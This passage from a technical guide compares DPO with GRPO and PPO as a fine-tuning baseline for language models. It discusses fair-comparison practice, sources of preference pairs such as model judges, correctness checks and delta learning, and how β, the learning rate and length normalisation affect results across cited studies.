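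| After SFT | 15.7 | 60.1 | 20.2 | 42.7 |
| SFT, then DPO | 23.8 | 58.3 | 19.9 | 46.4 |
| SFT, then PPO | 31.2 | 53.5 | 20.0 | 46.9 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 35.5 | 50.0 | 19.4 | 49.3 |

GRPO beat DPO on chat from all eight starting points, by 9 to 14 points. On IFEval, DPO beat GRPO from seven of the eight. None of the three methods improved the average IFEval score, but DPO reduced it the least. Bhaskar and colleagues attribute the IFEval results to the reward model, which does not reliably detect whether a response has followed an instruction about commas.

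GRPO may have moved the policy further than DPO did towards outputs the reward model scores highly. This would fit both results, since the policy would gain more where those scores are accurate and lose more where they are not. If so, DPO's results partly reflect a smaller change to the policy. A plot of reward against KL divergence, like the one from the 2023 sentiment experiment, would help to distinguish a smaller change from poor optimisation.

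The learning rate alone doesn't explain the gap. GRPO's rate was about three times DPO's on the base models but the same on the instruction-tuned ones, and its average lead on chat was nearly 12 points in both groups. The best rate may differ between the two losses, though, and Bhaskar and colleagues say they did not tune the settings extensively. They also had people compare some responses blind, but only from two GRPO models and a larger Llama model, so GRPO's lead over DPO on chat was measured only by automatic judges.

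They call their version of DPO on-policy because the pairs came from the model they were about to train. But they sampled these pairs only once, so the data became offline as soon as the policy began to change. This seems to have mattered most when they skipped SFT and trained the base models directly. Without written plans, Llama's chat score was −28.4 before training, −24.0 after DPO, 7.3 after PPO and 9.8 after GRPO. Most of a base model's first attempts at conversation are poor, and DPO had to learn from pairs of them, while GRPO could compare better responses as the policy improved. PPO could do this too, but it lowered Qwen's score from −19.8 to −22.0, while DPO raised it to 0.9 and GRPO to 23.5.

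Even where DPO scored lower than GRPO, it led to the same conclusion on the paper's main question, which was whether writing a plan first improves chat responses. After SFT, planning added an average of 4.7 points to the chat score under DPO and 5.7 under GRPO. The team could have learned from a low-compute DPO experiment that planning helps, but they would have badly underestimated the best score they could reach.

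Zeng and Huang (2026), by contrast, chose DPO over GRPO when adapting a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to statistics in *StatLLaMA*. They tried GRPO first but abandoned it because its results were too sensitive to its settings. Their tests included GSM8K, ARC (a set of school science questions), and 287 multiple-choice questions from AP Statistics practice exams.

They tried GRPO on two fine-tuned checkpoints and DPO on three, with only one checkpoint in common. These are the results from that one:

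| Training after the shared SFT checkpoint | GSM8K | AP Statistics | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 39.7% | 40.4% |
| GRPO, first setting | 55.4% | 40.1% | 39.9% |
| GRPO, second setting | 54.0% | 40.4% | 39.9% |
| GRPO, third setting | 57.2% | 40.1% | 35.3% |
| DPO | 57.9% | 40.1% | 40.3% |

DPO did less damage than GRPO, but it didn't improve the model much. Its gain on AP Statistics is one more correct answer out of 287. On GSM8K, it beats the best GRPO run by nine questions out of 1,319, a difference chance could easily produce. Its five-point lead over the third GRPO setting on ARC is harder to attribute to chance, but the other two GRPO settings nearly match DPO on that benchmark.

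DPO's stronger results come from two other checkpoints, which had lost more of their general ability during SFT. On one of them, DPO raised GSM8K from 54.6% to 59.0% and ARC from 40.6% to 41.8%. Zeng and Huang did not try GRPO on either, so nobody knows whether it would have recovered as much. The methods also used different data, with DPO training on about 2,400 pairs each for statistics and maths, and GRPO on 2,255 statistics examples mixed with 1,000 or 4,000 GSM8K training problems. The SFT stage for the shared checkpoint had already used those statistics examples, so GRPO had less new material.

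DPO was not always the stable choice in that project. When Zeng and Huang started from the base model instead of the instruction-tuned one, DPO cut the GSM8K score from 33.9% to 27.9% in one pipeline and from 36.5% to 27.0% in another. They suggest that the base model understood instructions too poorly to learn from the preferences. These drops and the failure on Llama without SFT suggest that a weak DPO result from a poor starting model may be due more to the model than to DPO.

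### Making the comparison fair

Every method in a comparison should start from the same checkpoint. In *StatLLaMA*, SFT runs on the same model with different data mixtures and training settings gave GSM8K accuracies between 51% and 59%. That range was wider than any difference between DPO and GRPO from the shared checkpoint. The methods should also use the same prompts, as in Bhaskar and colleagues' chat experiments.

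Both methods should also be trained on judgements from the same source. If GRPO learns from a program that checks answers against the correct ones while DPO learns from a language model's ratings of style, the result mostly reflects the difference in labels. A fairer DPO run would sample several solutions to each problem, check them with the same program and pair a correct solution with a wrong one. If the samples are all correct or all wrong, DPO has no pair to train on, but GRPO also learns nothing from such a group, so this restriction doesn't favour either method.

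Unequal tuning can make one of two equally good methods look better. Suppose that random variation between runs has a standard deviation of one point on the benchmark. If a team tries ten settings of its new method and reports the best score, that score will be about 1.5 points above the method's average even if the settings make no difference. A single DPO run with default settings has no such advantage. In a fair comparison, both methods get the same number of trials, or the same amount of computation for trials, and the team chooses the best settings using questions that are not in the final test. Sampling temperature should be tuned in the same way. Tuning DPO takes relatively little computation because a sweep over β and the learning rate can reuse the same preference pairs.

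Repeating the chosen runs of DPO and the method compared with it, using different random seeds, shows how much of the gap between them could be due to chance. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of one point, three runs of each method leave a standard error of 0.8 points on the difference between their averages, so a one-point lead could easily be due to chance. A limited number of test questions adds uncertainty that more seeds can't remove. At 40% accuracy on 287 questions, the standard error from this source is 2.9 points.

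Reported compute should include generation, labelling and the tuning runs, because counting only the final training run understates how much DPO needs. Testing more than one kind of ability also helps. In the experiments of Bhaskar and colleagues, the three methods ranked in the opposite order on IFEval from their order on the chat benchmarks.

Many papers report a win over DPO with default settings. This result is useful to a team that would otherwise have used those defaults on a similar model and task, but it doesn't show that the DPO loss caused the gap. A different β might have closed it, or the rival method might have had better labels. Even a win over a well-tuned DPO run could come from fresh data rather than the loss, since PPO and GRPO learn from fresh responses and offline DPO does not. Another DPO run, with pairs regenerated from the current policy every few hundred steps and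 labeled by the same judge, would show how much of the advantage comes from fresh data.

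## Choosing the preference pairs

DPO trains a model only on the contrasts between the responses in its preference pairs, so choosing the pairs comes before choosing any settings. Training can exaggerate the difference between two responses, taking the model much further in that direction than either response goes.

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, showed this with a deliberately trivial preference. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which averages 5.9 bold headings per response, on pairs of a chosen response with three headings and a rejected one with two. SFT on the three-heading responses lowered the average to 4.4, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 81.1, with nearly every word turned into a heading. Swapping the labels lowered the average to 1.1, and using three headings on both sides left it almost unchanged at 6.1. No response in the data had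 more than three headings, but the model learned that more headings were better, and the pairs set no upper limit.

### Human comparisons and model judges

Human comparisons teach a model what people like in a response, but the labels are noisy. OpenAI's labellers agreed with each other 73% of the time. If they share one ranking and disagree only because of independent mistakes, about 16% of their labels are wrong. Independent mistakes average out over many pairs, but biases that labellers share do not. Someone who can't verify a long proof has to judge it by its length, confident tone and layout, and DPO then strengthens those features whether or not the proof is right.

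A model judge costs less per label than a human annotator. Tülu 3, an open post-training recipe built on Llama 3, began with 271,000 prompts. Its developers collected responses from several strong models, had GPT-4o score them, and paired the highest-scoring response with a lower-scoring one. Geng and colleagues estimate that the scoring cost about $10,000. They also cite an estimate that GPT-4 agrees with human annotators around 65% of the time.

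*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) lists earlier findings that length, formatting and similarity between the judge and the model that wrote the response sway the judge's verdict. On a maths problem, a judge that favours tidy solutions can mark a tidy but wrong one as chosen.

### Correct solutions against wrong ones

Using a program to label solutions and pairing correct ones with wrong ones avoids the judge's taste, but other shortcuts remain. If the program marks a response wrong because it ran out of space before the final answer, brevity helps predict the label. A solution also counts as chosen if two errors cancel out to give the right answer. These pairs compare solutions without requiring the model to judge either one, unlike the pairs that train verdicts on answers (see the section on checking for errors).

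Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, tested how much the correctness label contributes. They sampled solutions to 3,500 maths problems from a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model and trained an 8-billion-parameter one on each of four sets of preference pairs: correct over wrong, correct over correct, wrong over wrong, and wrong over correct. The model averaged about 71.1% on maths benchmarks before this training, and all four sets improved its score, including wrong over correct. Correct over wrong did best, at 73.0%, and wrong over wrong did worst, at 71.9%.

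Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the signal comes from the quality of the reasoning and not from the final answer. They may be right, but all the solutions came from the same model, and opposite labels both produced gains. Part of the gain may therefore come from something common to all four runs, such as extra training on step-by-step solutions. The correctness label itself seems to add about a point in this experiment.

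### Delta learning

The fourth source of pairs is two models of different sizes from the same family. A team generates one response with each and marks the larger model's response as chosen, without using a judge or a checker. This relies on what Geng and colleagues call *delta learning*, the idea that the gap in quality between the two responses matters more than the quality of either, so a model can improve by training on pairs in which neither response is better than its own.

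They tested it on Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the Tülu 3 model before preference training, and kept the original prompts. The average covers 11 benchmarks.

| Pairs used for DPO | Average | GSM8K | IFEval | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.2 | 76.0 | 71.3 | 31.2 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 | 79.8 | 72.5 | 39.9 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B over 1B | 61.1 | 81.5 | 75.0 | 40.9 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 | 83.4 | 78.6 | 42.6 |
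| Original Tülu 3 pairs, scored by GPT-4o | 63.0 | 84.2 | 80.4 | 42.6 |

The best of these small-model sets matched the original pairs, and generating its responses took about 6% as much computation. The GSM8K column has the clearest evidence for delta learning. The 1.5B Qwen model scores only 66.2 on GSM8K, yet training Tülu to prefer that model's answers to those of a still weaker model raised Tülu's score from 76.0 to 79.8. The MATH column is weaker evidence. All three models that wrote the chosen responses already beat Tülu on MATH, with the 3B Qwen model scoring 63.1, so some of the gain may come from learning from better responses.

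Two controls support the role of the gap. In the first, a separate experiment, Geng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own responses to those of a 3B model from the same family. Its average over eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3, while SFT on the same responses lowered it to 62.7 and reversing the preference lowered it to 63.2. These differences are small but in the predicted directions. The second control replaced the size rule with GPT-4o's judgement on the best Qwen pairs. The two methods chose the same response 80.5% of the time, and training on GPT-4o's choices gave a score of 62.9, compared with 63.4 for the size rule.

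A larger quality gap between the chosen and rejected responses helps only up to a point. Geng and colleagues built 21 pair sets from the seven sizes of Qwen 2.5 and had GPT-4o rate the responses from 1 to 5. The benchmark average rose with the rating gap until the gap reached about 0.55, then levelled off. Tülu became worse than before training on two of the sets, in which the chosen responses came from the 72B model and the rejected ones from the 32B or 14B model. In both cases, the chosen and rejected responses all became less likely during training. Geng and colleagues suspect that both responses were far better than Tülu's own, and that DPO was therefore making good behaviour less likely.

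They also prove a version of the idea for logistic regression, a simple linear classifier. Each classifier is represented by a vector θ of length 1, and α is its inner product with the vector of a perfect classifier. Training a student to prefer teacher c's labels to teacher r's moves it in the direction θ_c − θ_r. The inner product of that direction with the perfect vector is α_c − α_r. This is positive whenever c is the better teacher, so the direction points partly towards the perfect classifier even if both teachers are poor. For example, teachers with 70% and 60% accuracy have α of 0.59 and 0.31, a difference of 0.28.

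The rest of the direction consists of the teachers' errors. If those errors are random and the space has many dimensions, they are almost at right angles to the student's own errors and do little harm. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such teacher pairs improve a student that is already 80% accurate.

Delta learning also works on long reasoning traces, according to Lee and colleagues. They compared pairs from two weak reasoning models, with s1-7B's trace chosen and s1-3B's rejected, against pairs of correct and wrong solutions from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1. DPO improved their 8B model by similar amounts on both, although SFT on the s1-7B traces made it worse. When they kept s1-3B's traces as the rejected side and took the chosen traces from increasingly strong models, maths scores hardly changed, but science and code scores rose.

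A judge model also rated each trace on several qualities, including whether each step follows from the one before. Training on the 5,000 pairs with the largest rating gaps worked about as well as training on all 16,500, and the step-to-step rating was the most reliable way to select those pairs.

### Telling the two models apart

The proof for logistic regression assumes that the teachers' errors point in random directions. But language models have consistent tendencies, so if one model writes every chosen response and another writes every rejected one, those tendencies predict the label across the whole dataset.

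Curci and colleagues give a formula for this. Take any feature of style, such as the use of headings. Let p_c be the share of the chosen model's responses that have it and p_r the share for the rejected model. A rule that looks only at this feature, and guesses when the two responses tie, recovers the label with

accuracy = ½ + ½ |p_c − p_r|.

If the chosen model uses headings in 80% of its responses and the rejected model in 20%, a rule that picks the response with headings, and guesses at random when both or neither have them, is right 80% of the time without using the content. More data from the same two models doesn't remove this pattern. Averaging over the whole dataset can also hide it. If the chosen model uses more headings than the rejected model in maths and fewer in code, the two gaps may cancel out, even though headings still predict the label within each subject.

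To test the effect, they took the prompts from a judged preference set designed for OLMo2-1B-SFT, had pairs of models write new responses, and marked the larger model's response as chosen. DPO on the original set raised the average of four benchmarks from 38.8 to 43.6, while DPO on the new sets lowered it by 0.14 points on average. Yet the policy ranked the chosen response above the rejected one much more often on the new pairs than on the judged ones, which suggests it had learned an easier way to tell them apart.

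Length was one such way. In the judged set, the chosen response was longer in 55% of pairs, by a median of 64 characters. When Qwen3-4B wrote the chosen responses and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected ones, the chosen response was longer in 82% of pairs, by 510 characters. With two Gemma 2 models, it was longer in 87%, by 723 characters. But the OLMo 2 pairs had almost no length gap and still trained poorly. Curci and colleagues therefore fitted a classifier to 11 formatting features of answers to GSM8K problems, leaving out length. Its AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly drawn chosen response above a randomly drawn rejected one, was 83% and 100% on the two pair sets they examined. Guessing would give 50%.

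This shows that the shortcut exists, but not that it caused the poor results, since they did not remove the style features and retrain. They did test the formula's prediction that drawing responses from many models should weaken the shortcut. When they used nine models, sorted into three tiers by benchmark scores without a judge, the average gain rose from 0.82 to 2.00 points for Gemma2-2B and from 0.55 to 1.45 for Qwen2-1.5B. It did not rise for Mistral-7B, and every result stayed well below the judged set's.

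These findings are hard to reconcile with those of Geng and colleagues, whose Qwen 2.5 pairs raised OLMo-2-7B-SFT from 50.0 to 55.0, matching the judged set for that model. The two studies used different generators and students of different sizes, and Curci and colleagues did not try the Qwen 2.5 pair that had worked best, so the cause of the conflict is unclear. For a baseline, size-labelled pairs are a reasonable, low-cost starting point, but a weak result from them is poor evidence against DPO until someone has tried a judged or mixed set.

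### Olmo 3 and InfiAlign

*Olmo 3* (2025) describes the preference data for the Think version of that open model family. Further SFT on reasoning traces from Qwen3 32B made the model worse, but DPO with the same traces as chosen responses improved it on a wide range of benchmarks. The developers made the rejected responses as poor as possible to widen the gap between the two sides. According to Curci and colleagues, they also found that judged pairs and size-labelled pairs complement each other.

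In *InfiAlign*, Cai, Lu and colleagues (2025) chose preference pairs to target their own model's mistakes. They picked problems with long reference solutions, assuming these were hard, and had their fine-tuned 7B model attempt them. A 32B model graded the maths and science answers, and a program ran the code. They used the longest wrong attempts as the rejected responses and verified solutions from stronger models, such as DeepSeek-R1, as the chosen ones. They did this for two checkpoints, one trained with SFT on 92,000 examples and the other on 165,000.

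| Benchmark | SFT, 92K | + DPO, 9K pairs | SFT, 165K | + DPO, 10K pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 56.46 | 61.04 | 63.75 | 61.25 |
| AIME 2025 | 43.39 | 44.06 | 42.19 | 47.45 |
| MATH-500 | 92.35 | 91.95 | 92.70 | 93.45 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 48.48 | 48.17 | 53.60 | 51.77 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 53.51 | 49.90 | 56.68 | 53.95 |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 34.05 | 34.54 | 36.20 | 35.30 |
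| Average | 54.70 | 54.94 | 57.52 | 57.20 |

The average improvement of 3.89% on the two AIME competitions reported in the abstract appears to be a relative increase, equivalent to 2.0 percentage points. AIME 2024 scores rose by 4.6 points for one checkpoint and fell by 2.5 for the other. Each competition has only 30 problems, so shifts of this size are hard to interpret even with 64 samples per problem. Scores on MMLU-Pro, a far larger test, fell for both checkpoints, by 3.6 and 2.7 points. DPO improved competition maths somewhat at the expense of other abilities and left the overall average unchanged.

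The pairs may be part of the problem. Every chosen solution came from a stronger model and every rejected one from the model in training, so the label also separates two styles of writing. Cai and colleagues compared two strong models as teachers for SFT and found that one used 78% more phrases such as "let me double-check" than the other. If the two sides of a pair differ in this way, DPO could teach the model to use more of these phrases without checking its work any better.

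### Borrowed pairs and the model's own samples

Sampling both responses from the model being trained removes the difference in authorship. The two shares in the formula of Curci and colleagues are then equal, except for features that correlate with answer quality. Sampling this way also puts the model's own mistakes into the data. Suppose the model often solves for the number of motorcycles in the car-park problem, then reports 12 cars. A borrowed dataset may never include that mistake, in which case no pair directly trains the model against it. The model's own samples will include it about as often as the model makes it.

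In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) work out how a single training step changes a response's probability in an idealised setting. The change depends on whether the response wins its comparisons more or less often than the policy's implicit rewards predict. If it wins 80% of the time and the prediction is 60%, its probability rises. If the prediction is 90%, its probability falls, even though it usually wins. A response that never appears in the data gets no signal, so its probability doesn't change.

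That last result holds only because the theory treats responses as separate. When Kim and colleagues trained a real network on one pair, the chosen response gained probability, but so did a similar response that wasn't in the pair.

In a larger experiment, they trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT on a public preference dataset, then replaced the chosen responses with the model's own best samples, as scored by a reward model. The new version beat the original 52.7% of the time. After a second round, with samples from the improved model, the win rate against the original rose to 58.6%. The first gain is modest, and because the rejected responses still came from the public dataset, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of fully self-generated pairs.

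Self-generated pairs have two drawbacks. Two samples from the same model often resemble each other closely, which is the situation in which Razin and colleagues found the worst likelihood displacement. The other appears when a team repeats the cycle of sampling, labelling and training. Chen and colleagues analyse such loops for a close relative of DPO called Identity Preference Optimization, and derive similar results for DPO. Let λ be the share of each round's data that comes from the current policy, and let α now stand for how closely the reference model follows the policy, from 0 (never updated) to 1 (replaced every round). With β in the usual DPO convention, the pull towards a single top response grows with

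λ / (β (1 − α)).

Moving α from 0 to 0.9 multiplies this tenfold. At α = 1, if the preferences form a consistent ranking, the policy eventually puts all its probability on one response. If they form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, it can swing between responses without settling. Chen and colleagues checked this by simulating the updates on about 5,000 small preference tables, each with four responses, so the speed of collapse in a real language model remains uncertain. Still, a team that wants to preserve several solution routes has a reason to keep a fixed reference model and include some outside data. The team could also select pairs for diversity (see the section on ways to add it).

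### Inspecting a pair set

A team can find many of these problems before training by examining a random sample of pairs. With 1,000 pairs, the margin of error on a percentage is about three percentage points. The team should make all four measurements below separately for maths, code and other subjects, because opposite gaps can cancel out when the subjects are combined.

1. **Length gap.** Count how often the chosen response is longer, and take the median difference. The judged set of Curci and colleagues, at 55%, is a useful point of comparison; above 80%, length alone predicts most labels. Then fit a simple classifier to formatting features, without length. If it separates chosen from rejected almost perfectly, add more generators or sample both sides from one model.

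2. **Same final answer.** Extract the final answers and count the pairs in which they match. Those pairs contain no contrast in correctness, so the model can learn only about reasoning or style from them. Where a checker exists, also count the pairs that prefer a wrong answer to a right one.

3. **Distinct solution routes.** For about 100 prompts, group the correct solutions by method, by hand or with a model whose groupings someone has checked. Count the routes among the chosen and the rejected responses separately. If algebra is always chosen and the method of swapping motorcycles for cars is always rejected, DPO will suppress a valid route.

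4. **Traces that contain a check.** Count the responses that actually test a result, for instance by putting 12 cars back into the wheel count, and ignore phrases that merely announce a check. Compare the two sides. If 30% of chosen traces and 50% of rejected ones contain a check, its absence predicts the label 60% of the time, and training may teach the model to check less. This can easily happen when the rejected traces are long, failed attempts at hard problems.

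## Setting β, the learning rate and the other hyperparameters

DPO's hyperparameters determine how far the policy moves in the direction set by the preference pairs, and a baseline with badly chosen settings can make almost any rival method look good. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the same pairs with different combinations of β and learning rate. They rated the results by Elo, a score based on head-to-head comparisons of chat responses. The best combination scored about 295 points above the worst, enough to win 84.5% of comparisons between the two. DPO's gain over the SFT checkpoint was only 176 points, and the worst combinations scored below that checkpoint.

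### What each setting does

β sets how wide the gap between the two log-ratios must be before the loss on a pair becomes small. Bringing the loss down to 0.127 takes a gap of 4 nats at β = 0.5, 20 nats at β = 0.1 and 200 nats at β = 0.01. A small β therefore lets the policy move much further from the reference model before the gradient fades.

β also multiplies the whole gradient, which might suggest that a smaller β means smaller steps. With Adam, the usual optimiser, this hardly matters, because Adam divides each update by the recent size of the gradients. Cutting β from 0.1 to 0.01 leaves the first steps about the same size. The difference comes later, when training at the smaller β is still pushing hard on pairs whose weight would already have faded at the larger one.

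The learning rate scales every update, and DPO needs a much lower one than SFT. Mahadik and colleagues used 3 × 10⁻⁵ for SFT and mostly 1 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻⁶ for DPO. DPO probably needs the lower rate because SFT's gradients shrink as the example text becomes probable, while DPO also lowers the log-probability of a rejected response, which has no lower limit. The common schedule raises the learning rate from zero over roughly the first 10% of updates, while Adam's estimates of gradient size are still unreliable, then lowers it linearly to zero.

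The batch size is the number of pairs that contribute to one update, typically 64 to 256. The GPUs don't have to process all the pairs at once. Mahadik and colleagues ran one pair at a time on each of eight GPUs and accumulated gradients over 16 rounds, for 128 pairs per update. Doubling the batch size halves the number of updates in a pass through the data, so the best learning rate may change.

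One epoch is a common choice for DPO. With a single label per pair, the loss keeps falling as the implicit reward gap between the preferred and rejected responses widens, so more epochs push the policy further on the same comparisons without adding information about what judges prefer.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) saves memory by freezing the model's weight matrices. It adds the product of two thin matrices, called an adapter, to each chosen weight matrix and trains only the thin matrices. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, it trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. *Forward versus Backward* (Nikazad and Ramanujan, 2026) used rank-16 adapters on the attention layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, about 0.25% of the model's parameters. At 16 bytes per parameter, full training of a model this size takes 128 GB, not counting working space. With LoRA, the frozen weights take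 16 GB at 16-bit precision, and adapters this small need less than 1 GB. Switching the adapters off recovers the reference model, so DPO doesn't need a second copy.

An adapter's rank limits the changes training can make to the model, which could reduce both what the model learns from DPO and the damage DPO does. Nikazad and Ramanujan used adapters in all their training runs, so their results don't show how much this restriction matters. Adapters tend to need a higher learning rate than full training, so a team that switches between the two should tune the rate again.

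### Published settings

Two recent technical reports give detailed DPO settings for reasoning models. *Limite 1B* (Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1-billion-parameter model built for mathematics. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) describes a 16-billion-parameter model that uses 2.8 billion parameters for each token. The table compares their settings with older ones and with those of Nikazad and Ramanujan.

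| Model or experiment | Log-ratio | β | Peak learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues, 2023 | summed | 0.1 (0.5 for summaries) | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| OLMo, 2024 | summed | 0.1 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Tülu 3 8B, 2024 | averaged | 5 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Olmo 3, 2025 | averaged | 5 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Llama-3.1-8B with adapters, 2026 | summed | 0.1 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Limite 1B, 2026 | averaged | 5 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Instella-MoE, 2026 | not stated | 5 | 8 × 10⁻⁸ |

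The learning rates differ by a factor of 125, but how far training can move the parameters also depends on the number of updates. Adam changes each parameter by at most roughly the learning rate in one update, so the sum of the learning rates over a run is a rough upper limit on how far a parameter can move. If the rate rises linearly from zero to its peak and then falls linearly back to zero, that sum is half the peak rate times the number of updates.

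Limite's DPO stage had 140 updates of 128 pairs each, and the learning rates over those updates sum to about 0.0002. Instella-MoE's had about 440 updates of 256 pairs each, three-quarters of a pass through 150,000 pairs, and its learning rates sum to about 0.00002. Instella-MoE trained on six times as many pairs, but its parameters could move only about a twelfth as far.

### Why β = 5 can be a weaker constraint than β = 0.1

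The values of β in the table fall into two groups because there are two versions of the loss. Standard DPO sums the log-ratio over a response's tokens. Length-normalised DPO averages it, so the implicit reward becomes

r̂(x, y) = (β / |y|) × log( π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ),

where |y| is the number of tokens in the response. Averaging therefore has the same effect as summing with β divided by the length. For 500-token responses, β = 5 on the average acts like 0.01 on the sum, a tenth of the usual default. For 50-token responses it acts like 0.1, and for a 10,000-token reasoning trace like 0.0005.

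Dividing a length-normalised β by response length gives an exactly equivalent standard β only when both responses have the same length. If the chosen response has 500 tokens and the rejected one has 250, a length-normalised β of 5 acts like a standard β of 0.01 on the first and 0.02 on the second. No single β in the standard loss can reproduce that, so length normalisation changes which pairs DPO learns from as well as the scale of β.

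Prignano and colleagues normalise by length because a summed reward mixes length with preference. Suppose the chosen response has 600 tokens, the rejected one has 200, and training raises the log-probability of every token in both by 0.01 nats. The summed log-ratios are 6 and 2 nats, so the chosen response leads by 4 nats only because it is longer. The average log-ratio is 0.01 nats for both responses, so normalising reduces the gap to zero.

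Length normalisation doesn't stop a model from learning to write longer responses. Limite's responses grew by at least 19% on all seven of its maths benchmarks after DPO. The chosen traces in its data came from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and the rejected ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter one. If the larger model reasons more thoroughly, for example, DPO can teach that habit and so lengthen the traces, whether or not the loss is normalised by length.

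Some papers also cause confusion by defining β as the reciprocal of the usual coefficient. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, multiply the KL penalty by 1/β, so their β = 10 corresponds to 0.1 in the standard convention. They report that a model becomes harder to steer towards other perspectives as β increases. They found that loosening the KL constraint causes the problem, but a reader who assumed the standard convention would conclude the opposite. A larger β holds the policy closer to the reference model if it multiplies the KL term in a paper's objective, and lets the policy move further away if it divides the term.

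### How the best settings change with the model and the data

Mahadik and colleagues tested five sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They trained each model on the same SFT data, then ran one pass of DPO (about 2,030 updates) through about 259,000 pairs from Dolci-Instruct-DPO, a dataset released with Olmo 3. They tried the same nine combinations on every size, using three learning rates (1, 2 and 4 × 10⁻⁶) and three values of β (0.01, 0.02 and 0.04, with summed log-ratios). They added more combinations where a wider range looked useful, for a total of up to 18 for the 4B model. Training and evaluation took 11,849 hours on H100 GPUs, including further runs on three Llama models and a second dataset.

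Mahadik and colleagues scored the results on eleven benchmarks. Four use a language model to judge chat responses. The other seven have fixed answers or rules, and include GSM8K, IFEval and tests of science and common sense. To combine the scores, they converted each one to standard deviations from its benchmark's mean, then took the average. The table gives the best learning rate and β at each size, and a dagger marks any learning rate that was the highest or lowest tested.

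| Qwen3 size | All eleven benchmarks | Four chat benchmarks | Seven fixed-answer benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 8 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 † | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.04 |
| 1.7B | 8 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 † | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.02 | 8 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 † |
| 4B | 2 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁷, 0.01 † | 2 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 |
| 8B | 1 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁷, 0.01 † | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 † |
| 14B | 4 × 10⁻⁷, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁷, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.02 † |

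Across all eleven benchmarks together, the best learning rate rose between the two smallest models, then fell by a factor of 20 as model size increased to 14B. The best β was 0.01 at every size, but this was the lowest value tested, so the true optimum may be lower. For 500-token responses, a β of 0.01 is equivalent to β = 5 with log-ratios averaged over tokens, so this result agrees better with the settings used for Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 than with the older default of 0.1.

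The best settings depend on what a team measures. At 8B, the best learning rate on the chat benchmarks was ten times lower than on the fixed-answer benchmarks. Different chat benchmarks gave similar rankings of the hyperparameter combinations, with average rank correlations between 0.47 and 0.84 depending on model size (1 means the same order and −1 the reverse). The rankings agreed less across the fixed-answer benchmarks, where the averages ran from −0.10 to 0.27, partly because these benchmarks test very different abilities. Settings chosen for one benchmark may therefore be poor for another, so a team that needs a baseline for mathematical reasoning should tune on mathematical reasoning tasks.

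Chat benchmarks could agree because their judges share a bias rather than because they measure quality. Mahadik and colleagues had a second model judge the same responses. For models of 1.7B parameters and up, the two judges ranked the nine shared combinations almost identically, with correlations of 0.90 or more, but at 0.6B the correlation was −0.27. Tuning chat settings on very small models to save compute is therefore risky.

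Loss on held-out preference pairs was a poor guide to choosing hyperparameters, although it is the most convenient measure. On a scale from 0 for the best combination to 1 for the worst, the combinations with the lowest validation loss averaged 0.53 over all benchmarks and 0.62 on chat. At 0.6B, the combination with the lowest loss was the worst for chat.

DPO loss is an unreliable guide to benchmark results, partly because it depends directly on β. A policy with a gap of 20 nats on a pair has a loss of 0.60 at β = 0.01 and 0.37 at β = 0.04, although its responses are the same. Even among runs with equal β, the correlation between low loss and good benchmark results ranged from −0.67 at 0.6B to 0.67 at 14B.

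Settings often failed to transfer between models. On the chat benchmarks, the rankings of the nine shared combinations were similar for the 0.6B and 1.7B models, and also similar among the three larger models, but every correlation between the two groups was negative. On all eleven benchmarks, the best shared combination for the 1.7B model was almost the worst for the 4B model, at 0.997 on the same scale. The 0.6B model's best combination did better on the 8B model, at 0.29, even though those two models differ more in size. Settings also transferred unreliably between families, with a correlation of −0.40 between the rankings for Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B.

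The choice of preference data mattered just as much. Mahadik and colleagues repeated the nine combinations on 60,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, another public dataset, starting from the same SFT checkpoints. For the 8B and 14B models, the best combination on each dataset was the worst on the other. A learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁶ with β = 0.01 worked best on Dolci, and 4 × 10⁻⁶ with β = 0.04 worked best on UltraFeedback.

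Some of this reversal may come from the length of the runs. One pass through UltraFeedback took about 470 updates, less than a quarter as many as Dolci, and the best learning rate was four times higher. The learning rate summed over all updates is therefore nearly the same in both cases, about 0.001. Run length would not explain the change in β, and the UltraFeedback optimum was at the edge of the grid, so this is only a partial explanation. Still, a team moving to a smaller dataset has reason to try a higher learning rate first.

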